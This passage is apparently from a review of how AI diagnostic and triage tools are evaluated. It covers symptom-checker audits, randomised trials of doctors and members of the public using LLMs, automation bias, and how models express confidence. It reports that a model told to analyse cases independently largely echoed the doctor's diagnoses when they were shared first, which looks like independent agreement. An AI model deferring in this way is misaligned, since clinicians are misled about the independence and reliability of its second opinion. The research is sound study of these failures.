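Kopka and Feufel propose the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF) to make audits more realistic and easier to compare. Evaluators first specify the intended use and users, such as members of the public deciding whether to seek care. They then draw vignettes from real patients' cases, in proportion to how often each kind of problem occurs among those users. Two panels of doctors decide the right advice for each case and settle disagreements by discussion.

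Next, the evaluators try the vignettes on a few tools and remove the vignettes that don't help distinguish good tools from bad ones. They keep at least 45. At least two people enter every case, following written rules and choosing "not sure" when the vignette doesn't answer the tool's question. If the tool gives them different advice, the majority answer counts.

The evaluators sort the advice into emergency, non-emergency and self-care, and check whether other ways of sorting it would change the results. They report how closely the people entering the cases agreed, the accuracy at each level of urgency, how often the advice was safe, and how strongly the tool tended to over-triage. A reader can use these figures to recalculate a tool's results for a different mix of patients.

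Some of the rules could hide dangerous failures. If a tool tells two of three people to seek emergency care and the third to stay at home, the majority rule scores it as correct, although a real user could be the third person. Reporting how often each answer occurs would be more informative, especially for LLMs. The selection rule could remove a case that strong tools miss and weak ones get right, as might happen with an emergency that looks mild. However, Kopka and Feufel allow evaluators to keep a case that every tool fails if doctors can solve it.

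If 5% of users had an emergency, a representative set of 45 vignettes would also contain only about two emergencies, too few to measure how often a tool misses them. Evaluators could include extra emergencies and then weight the results to match real use, as the Boston record review did with its high-risk patients.

SCARF does not specify how to handle LLMs' varying answers or how to score diagnoses, as opposed to triage advice. It also does not resolve the dispute over formats, for which Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing the same cases with both free-text and forced answers. They also recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before researchers score its advice.

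Kopka and Feufel see these audits as a way to choose which tools deserve further testing. A tool that does well should next be tested with members of the public, to see whether they make better decisions with it than without it, as in an experiment described in the next section. It would go into a clinical trial with real patients only after that.

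## Randomised experiments with doctors and members of the public

An audit shows what a tool replies when a researcher types in a prepared case. It can't show what an ordinary user would type, whether they would believe the reply, or whether they would have reached the same answer without the tool. To find out, researchers give people the same cases and randomly choose who may use the tool. People who choose to consult a chatbot may be more worried or better informed than people who don't, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their answers probably comes from the tool.

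A randomised experiment measures a tool's net effect on its users' accuracy, which is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils. Testing the tool alone measures neither. If a model is right in 80% of cases but its users already knew the answer in all of those, it corrects nothing and can only mislead them in the other 20%.

### GPT-4 and six unpublished cases

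*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors were randomly assigned to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. About half were still in training, and most practised internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases from the 105 used to test DXplain and three other programs in 1994. The cases were unpublished, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The trial's researchers also replaced telltale terms, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

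For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to marked every part. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% per case, and the others scored 74%. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, and the data were consistent with anything from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this range excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

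GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. This became the trial's most quoted result, but it comes from three runs through six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The marking may also have favoured the model. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, much of the rest depended on listing relevant findings, and sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis lost no marks. A doctor with about ten minutes per case may not bother to type a finding they know, while a model can write out every relevant finding in seconds.

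The doctors gained little from GPT-4 even though they used it. Junior doctors in the English children's units had rarely opened Isabel, but all 22 doctors in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had used the model. Five of the 25 doctors in the group had never used an LLM before, though, and four had used one only once.

GPT-4 seems to have helped more with decisions about managing a patient's care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a similar trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases involving such decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

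### Later trials with other tools

Five later trials asked much the same question with different tools and doctors.

AMIE is an LLM that Google adapted for diagnosis. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians read 302 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each wrote a list of diagnoses without help. One of the two, chosen at random, could then revise their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could use AMIE as well.

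Qazi and colleagues recruited 60 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in how to use LLMs. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for the 58 who finished. Half could use an LLM alongside their usual resources for up to six cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave up to ten difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group gave an answer, read a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then change their answer.

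*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied something closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with an LLM playing the patient. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, a program from the Spanish company Medsys AI followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. One of the researchers works for the company.

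MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM system that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors in Germany and Norway three published cases of rare rheumatic disease.

| Tool and doctors | Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, US doctors | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
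| AMIE, 20 clinicians | Right diagnosis in first ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| LLM, trained Pakistani doctors | Reasoning score | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| GPT-5, mostly kidney specialists | Right diagnosis in first three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Medsys AI, Spanish family doctors | Right diagnosis in first three | 62.3% | 74.6% | – |
| Prof. Valmed, German and Norwegian doctors | Right diagnosis in first three | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |

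The gains for GPT-4 and Prof. Valmed could be due to chance. The other gains are statistically significant, but they range from 7 to almost 30 points.

Part of that range comes from what the comparison doctors could use. In the kidney and Spanish trials, they had no outside help, although doctors would normally use some for a hard case. In the AMIE trial, search engines and references alone raised one group from 36.1% to 44.4%. The group with AMIE started lower, at about 31%, and rose to 51.7%. Without the search group, the whole 20-point rise would have looked like AMIE's effect. Compared with that group, AMIE added about 7 points based on final scores, or about 12 based on improvement.

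McDuff and colleagues also counted corrections and losses separately. After clinicians used AMIE, the right diagnosis appeared on 73 lists that had lacked it and dropped off 11 that had included it. With search alone, the figures were 37 and 12. AMIE therefore led to about twice as many corrections as search, with no more losses. But clinicians put the right diagnosis first about as often with AMIE (25.2% of cases) as with search (24.3%).

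Qazi and colleagues conclude from their 27.5-point adjusted gain that doctors need AI education. This may be true, but their trial didn't test it, because the doctors in both groups had received the training. To measure the training's effect, they would have needed a group of untrained doctors using the same LLM. The gain may also have been large because the comparison doctors scored low, which left far more room for improvement than the 74% in the American trial.

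A tool also helps people more with conditions they know less about. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with an LLM got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the LLM named the disease, and none of those without it did.

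Prof. Valmed's advantage was speed. Doctors who used it took an average of 94 seconds per case, against 206 for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, against 35.0%. The saved time is a benefit if doctors skip only a search for information that the program supplies, but if they skip the thinking that would have exposed a bad suggestion, a busy clinic may lose that time later. Three cases are too few to tell which happened. Knitza and colleagues did see signs of over-reliance. The doctors' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% when they used the program, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%.

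### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

An AI system can give its answer before the doctor forms a view, which risks anchoring the doctor, or afterwards, when the doctor may be reluctant to change their mind. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using the same six cases and scoring scheme as the American trial of GPT-4. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions on how to work with a clinician.

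Twenty-seven doctors pasted the case into the AI, read its analysis and then answered. The other 43 answered first with their usual resources, pasted in both the case and their answers, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could produce a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would directly affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better, though with groups this small the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. The AI alone averaged 87%.

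Everett and colleagues compared both groups with a score of 75% for doctors without AI. They attribute the improvement, which the earlier trial had not found, to the design of the system and not to a better model. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it has two gaps. Their doctors had more experience with LLMs, and the 75% is the average for the first answers of the 43 doctors who knew they would soon see the AI's view and could revise, not the score of a separate group.

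People may try less hard on an answer they expect to change. In the kidney trial, the AI group was right in 25.4% of cases before it saw GPT-5's suggestions, while the comparison group was right in 37.2%. The AI group improved by 32 points over its own first answers but finished 20 points above the comparison group. The Prof. Valmed trial showed a similar pattern, with doctors rising from 22% to 33% while the comparison doctors reached 35%. The problem is probably smaller for Everett and colleagues, because a separate group in the earlier American trial scored 74% on the same cases.

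The doctors' opinions also influenced the AI, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first and in 3% when the AI had. Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency to copy when they tested models without users. A doctor who shares their diagnoses before asking the AI for a second opinion may get the same diagnoses back, which would look like independent agreement.

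It may therefore be best to record independent answers from the doctor and the AI before either receives the other's, an order neither group used.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Among doctors who answered before reading the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read it and fell in 12. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when it is wrong.

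In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial that measured this bias in 44 Pakistani doctors. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations were sound for half the doctors, but for the other half the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

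Doctors offered sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

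The trial shows that wrong advice from ChatGPT can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that they would have done better without ChatGPT, because no group worked without it. Tools also don't normally give seriously wrong advice half the time, as in this trial. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each of them. A tool that made such errors in one case out of 20 would then lower scores by about 1.4 points on average, which a modest benefit in the other 19 could outweigh. But the loss per error might be greater when errors are rare, since a doctor who has seen 15 good answers in a row has less reason to check the next.

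A doctor who makes the same mistake as a program may not have been influenced by it, because a case can mislead both in the same way. To allow for this, Cusacovich and colleagues had their program produce suggestions in every consultation but hid them from the doctor in some. When the program's main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. On these figures, more than two-thirds of the matching mistakes among doctors who could see the suggestion would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to automation bias or, with so few consultations, chance.

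In the kidney trial, Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. This seems to be weaker evidence that doctors resist bad advice than it looks. Resistance can only be measured among doctors who received bad advice, but the 69 appears to include all the initially right answers in the AI group, even those for which GPT-5 was also right.

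Rodman and Zwaan's editorial pointed out that a colleague's second opinion can also be wrong. An AI system should not have to meet a standard that no consultant could meet. Automation bias would be a special danger only if doctors were more willing to accept an error from a machine than from a person, or less able to recognise it. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same wrong opinion and telling one group that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from a colleague, but none of these trials did.

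Warnings can reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors received recommendations from GPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. The half who also saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy, produced by three other LLMs, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The doctors could see from the ratings which recommendations to doubt, which a general reminder to be careful would not have shown them. The ratings would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

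### Why a doctor with a model often does worse than the model

In most of these trials, the tool alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their trial wrote poor prompts. The doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

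Poor prompting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because doctors in the kidney trial wrote no prompts and only read GPT-5's finished suggestion. In 178 instances the doctor had been wrong and the suggestion was right, but the doctor adopted the right answer in only 85 of them (48%). The case was well described and the right answer was on the screen, so the doctors who didn't adopt it had failed to recognise it.

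A hypothetical example shows how hard it is for a doctor to improve on a strong model. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who always accepts its answer also gets 80 right. A doctor who wrongly rejects only one in ten of the right answers loses eight cases, and must correct more than eight of the model's 20 errors, or over 40%, to do better than the model alone.

An essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, concludes from this kind of evidence that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. The medical students in the rheumatology trial were an exception, because they did better with the LLM than it did alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors came within 2 to 5 points of the AI, a gap that could be due to chance. So the shortfall varies, and may depend partly on how a system presents its advice.

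Doctors may benefit less from AI advice when it is presented as a list. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for an LLM's advice to doctors reading medical images. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points over no advice and a differential diagnosis raised it by 2.5 points, though either gain could be due to chance. This is only one radiology experiment, but a list leaves the doctor to choose among the entries, and the kidney trial suggests that doctors find even a single right answer hard to accept.

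None of this justifies leaving the doctor out, because a model tested on a written case receives findings that someone has already collected and reported in full. An experiment with members of the public shows what happens when nobody does this.

### Members of the public

From August to October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions including a cold, gallstones, a clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Each described the person's symptoms, life and medical history, with some irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named any conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had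 listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a comparison group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the comparison group used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, a little under half of the comparison group did. The comparison group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that doctors would want to rule out.

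The models were much less accurate at choosing the course of action, getting it right 56.3% of the time by themselves. Participants were right about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find where information was lost. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. They therefore failed to name one in about a quarter of the cases that they could solve from the full text. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants gave only part of the necessary information at first, and seven of those added more later.

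The larger loss came afterwards. Participants received a relevant suggestion about two-thirds of the time but included one in their answer only about a third of the time. The suggestions help to explain this. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' lists. Among the conditions that participants went on to name, 38.7% were on the lists, so people picked from the chatbot's suggestions hardly better than chance. This is a problem for any tool that gives a patient a list, because the patient lacks the knowledge to sort it.

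The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants lived in Britain. Some participants limited what they could learn by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress. One held back information to test whether the chatbot would get the answer without it.

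The experiment gave the comparison group a small advantage. The scenarios began from British clinical guidance, which a website written for British patients is likely to match well. The chatbot users also had to use the model, even if they would have preferred the website. People who choose a chatbot because they know how to use one might do better. But every participant worked from a clear written account of the symptoms, which a person who is ill and frightened doesn't have.

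Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions had little relation to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios. Several of the studies described earlier also used simulated patients, including the one on patients with a fixed belief about their illness, so the effect sizes in those studies may not carry over to people.

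All three chatbots are now old, so the next step is to repeat the experiment with newer ones. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers says that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But triage studies such as the ChatGPT Health audit use prepared text, so they can't show whether people now describe their symptoms better or understand the replies. More medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, since the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time.

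A model that asked better questions might do better. Doctors rely heavily on the patient's history to make a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. The paper also tests whether newer models ask key questions before giving advice, though without human users. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji writes that clinicians work out diagnoses from incomplete, unstructured information every day, and that patient-facing tools have yet to pass this test.

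### Limits of written-case experiments

These trials used few cases. Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues used the same six, so the second trial shows that a different system can work better on those cases but provides no evidence about other diseases. The Prof. Valmed trial used three. Recruiting more doctors makes the average for those cases more precise but does not make the cases more representative. If a tool is weak on one of six cases, its score falls sharply, but the trial would have missed that weakness if the researchers had chosen a different case.

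Participation was also uneven. The 97 unpaid participants in the kidney trial completed 556 of 970 possible case evaluations. Doctors who volunteer for an AI study probably like the technology more than their colleagues do. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 91% of participants were open to using AI for complex reasoning before they began.

Several of the trials with doctors allowed a single session of 60 to 75 minutes. Doctors worked through more cases in the AMIE trial (about 30 each) and the Spanish trial (about 20 each), but no trial followed doctors through months of ordinary use. The trials therefore can't show whether doctors would learn which of a tool's suggestions to trust, or would stop checking them. The doctors also couldn't send a patient home and see what happened, which is one of the best diagnostic tests they have. The Spanish consultations came closest to practice because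 the doctors had to ask for the facts, but the patients were programs instructed to answer every question accurately. A later section describes trials in working clinics, which have to deal with the conditions missing here.

For judging an AI second opinion, the most serious omission in these experiments is that they did not measure harm from extra suggestions. The American scoring scheme gave points for plausible diagnoses but deducted none for implausible ones. Doctors in the Prof. Valmed experiment could give three answers without losing points if two were wrong. McDuff and colleagues did ask a specialist to rate how appropriate each list was, and lists made with AMIE scored higher than those made with search (4.06 against 3.80 out of 5). That suggests the additions were sensible, though even sensible additions can lead to scans.

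The lengths of the lists give a rough idea of how many wrong diagnoses were added along with the right ones. Clinicians listed an average of 6.4 diagnoses without help and 7.6 with AMIE. For every 100 cases, that is about 117 more entries and about 21 more lists with the right diagnosis, so roughly 96 of the additional entries were wrong. That may be acceptable for patients with the mysterious illnesses in the *New England Journal*, where finding the disease can justify several fruitless tests. Among ordinary patients, the right additions would be much rarer, without a similar drop in wrong ones.

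A written-case experiment could measure some of this if it included patients with minor complaints and counted the tests that doctors in both groups ordered for diseases the patients didn't have. Bean and colleagues checked for a related problem, whether chatbots made people overestimate the urgency of their symptoms, and found no significant evidence that they did. The trials with doctors gave credit for useful next steps but did not count unnecessary ones.

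## Studies of how uncertainty is expressed and understood

In the randomised experiments, people often rejected a tool's right answers and accepted its wrong ones. They would choose better if the tool's stated confidence showed which answers to trust. Researchers have studied how well stated confidence does this for doctors and LLMs.

### Doctors' confidence

In a 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in stages, beginning with the patient's history. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

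The experiment can't show exactly how overconfident the doctors were, because a confidence rating of 6.4 doesn't mean a doctor expects to be right 64% of the time. But a patient or colleague could hardly tell from a drop of less than one point that accuracy had fallen by about nine-tenths. More confident doctors also requested fewer additional tests. This adds to the doubts about tools such as Isabel that doctors open only when they feel unsure.

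### How patients react to a doctor's doubt

A doctor who feels unsure has to decide whether to tell the patient. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, found that doctors responding to written cases handled this very differently. Some expected that admitting doubt would worry patients, and others that it would reassure them. Doctors commonly told patients when to seek care again, which British doctors call safety-netting, but often didn't mention that the diagnosis might be wrong. The review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes interviews with 25 British family doctors who agreed that they should explain their uncertainty. They said they didn't always do so because of short appointments and patients who want clear answers.

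How doctors word their uncertainty seems to affect how people respond to them. Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, randomly assigned 71 parents to read one of three accounts of a doctor discussing a sick child. In these accounts, the doctor either was "not sure" of the diagnosis, named several possible diagnoses, or described one as most likely. Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the advice. Parents responded about equally well to the other two accounts.

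A later British experiment gave more support for telling patients about uncertainty. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 adults two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed uncertainty in only one of the videos. About 64% of participants preferred the uncertain doctor, even though that video raised worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Trust in the doctor, desire for more tests and stated willingness to come back did not differ significantly between the videos.

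Some participants explained their choice by saying they felt reassured that the doctor had considered cancer, while others said the mention of it frightened them. Most participants had a degree, two-thirds were over 50, and nobody was waiting for their own diagnosis, so patients in a clinic might react differently.

One way to reconcile the two experiments is that the doctor in the British video explained which diseases were unlikely and why, which may be more acceptable than a bare "not sure". *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, also found that reactions to explicit doubt were mixed, but better when the doctor listened to the patient's concerns as well. A differential diagnosis from software resembles the version in which Bhise and colleagues' doctor named several possibilities, which parents accepted, but software can't notice that a patient looks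 frightened.

### Three signals from a model

An LLM can express uncertainty in words, such as "likely" or "possibly", or as a percentage if the prompt asks for one. A program can also estimate the model's uncertainty by giving it the same case several times and counting how often the answers match.

*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (2026) tested this third signal by collecting five answers to each multiple-choice question. The five answers included an average of 2.25 different options when the most common answer was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. Disagreement is therefore only a weak warning of error, since all five answers matched in just 15.3% of the cases where the most common answer was right. Checking for disagreement also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

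*Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated a prompt to GPT-4, the right diagnosis moved up the list in 63 cases, moved down in 56 and stayed in place in 82. The share of lists with the right diagnosis in the first ten stayed between 69% and 72%. A stable average score can therefore hide changes in individual patients' lists, and someone who asks only once won't see them.

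Developers can also estimate a model's confidence from token probabilities, the numbers it calculates when choosing each piece of text. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that these were a better guide to accuracy than stated percentages on medical exam questions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested models as they received more information about a patient, and found that stated confidence followed accuracy more consistently than token probabilities across models and datasets. For Llama 3.1, token probabilities worked well on exam questions but poorly on two other sets of cases. Exam results may therefore not show which signal to use in a consultation.

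### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers check a model's calibration by grouping its answers by stated confidence, then comparing the confidence in each group with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The model is 10 points too confident in the first group and 10 points too cautious in the second. These errors cancel out overall, so its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%. The expected calibration error averages the gaps without regard to direction, weighting each group by its size. Here it is 10 points, or 0.10.

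If the model assigned 75% confidence to all 100 diagnoses, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 25 mistakes. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.195, and the one that always assigns 75% scores 0.188. A reader who looked only at this score would choose the less informative model, so researchers should also report whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

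*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT Health's answers from the January audit with four small open models' answers to the same 78 triage vignettes. It reported each model's accuracy and how far that accuracy differed from the model's average stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct triage advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 81.9% | 84.6% |
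| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 81.2% | 50.0% |

Every model stated a confidence of about 80%, however accurate it was, much as the doctors' ratings in 2013 barely changed with difficulty. This is a simpler description than Marimuthu and colleagues' suggestion that the weaker models are less aware of their mistakes. ChatGPT Health appears well calibrated here mainly because its accuracy was also close to 80%. In the audit, its average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

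### Calibration in newer models

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had six models answer 2,000 medical exam questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was right most often (91.1%) and had a calibration error of 6.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 6.0 points, and GPT-4o the highest, 12.7. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident.

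The average error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown some error by chance. But Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that how reliable a model's uncertainty is depends on the specialty and the type of question. Underconfidence adds to the error, and a model can be 10 points overconfident without being highly confident in its wrong answers. Boie and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an error of 10 points means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong.

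The most encouraging result comes from rheumatology. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 90% to 170 of 172 exam answers, and all 170 were right. On the written cases described earlier, it gave a probability that high less than half the time. Its confidence fell when the task became harder, as the doctors' confidence in 2013 should have. Both tests covered only one specialty and supplied the possible answers, which clinicians don't have when they see a patient.

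Comparing several models won't always reveal a confident mistake. Three other models in the rheumatology study were all confidently wrong about the same negatively worded question on temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries in the head.

Older models did much worse when explaining radiology to patients. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) reports that models were highly confident in 88.4% of their most serious errors. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

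### Declining to answer

Stating low confidence is different from declining to answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) points out that a model may express low confidence and still answer because its developers have made it favour responsiveness. Better calibration would not correct this tendency to answer.

Handler and colleagues found that models often chose a wrong option on exam questions that had no right one. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA* with a way of declining. GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time when the option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Any of the three would have avoided a wrong diagnosis, so an abstention rate based on one wording partly measures the effect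 of that wording.

Models also seem to react too little to missing information. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from exam questions and found that this raised models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report that models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question.

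Some tests reward guessing. *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of rare immune disorders, counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guess could never score worse than admitting ignorance.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, had three models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more finding and passing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's information, without telling them how much was missing. The models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time when it had three-quarters of the information. Qwen 3.8 asked for another finding in half the cases even when it had all the information. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a doctor might also want a test that the record doesn't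 contain.

Yang and Wu then checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the finding it had requested with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after seeing the finding it requested and 57.1% of the time after seeing the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were right about equally often in both cases (64.8% and 66.7%). The findings it requested may therefore have led it to make a diagnosis more often without improving its accuracy.

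With options beyond diagnosing or abstaining, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it made with only those two, but it also lost 43 of the 105 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do and how long the patient would wait for a clinician. The cautious prompt that Handler and colleagues tested seems to have less of a downside, because on open-ended questions with enough information it did not make the models ask for clarification or refer people elsewhere more often.

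### What readers do with these signals

Words such as "likely" and "common" mean different things to different people. In an experiment by Knapp and colleagues (2004), patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect of a drug estimated their risk at 34% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, estimated 8%. The survey by Morgan and colleagues showed that doctors also overestimate probabilities, so they might benefit from numbers too. But a number helps only if it is accurate, and readers may mistake an invented "80%" for a measurement.

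Wording can still make people more careful. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which members of the public answered medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and were more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The phrase that made parents trust a doctor less may therefore be useful in software, where trust can be too high. Doctors also responded to warnings in the trial that showed them accuracy ratings for each recommendation.

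Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of LLM answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A wrong diagnosis may therefore persuade more people when it comes with a long, fluent explanation.

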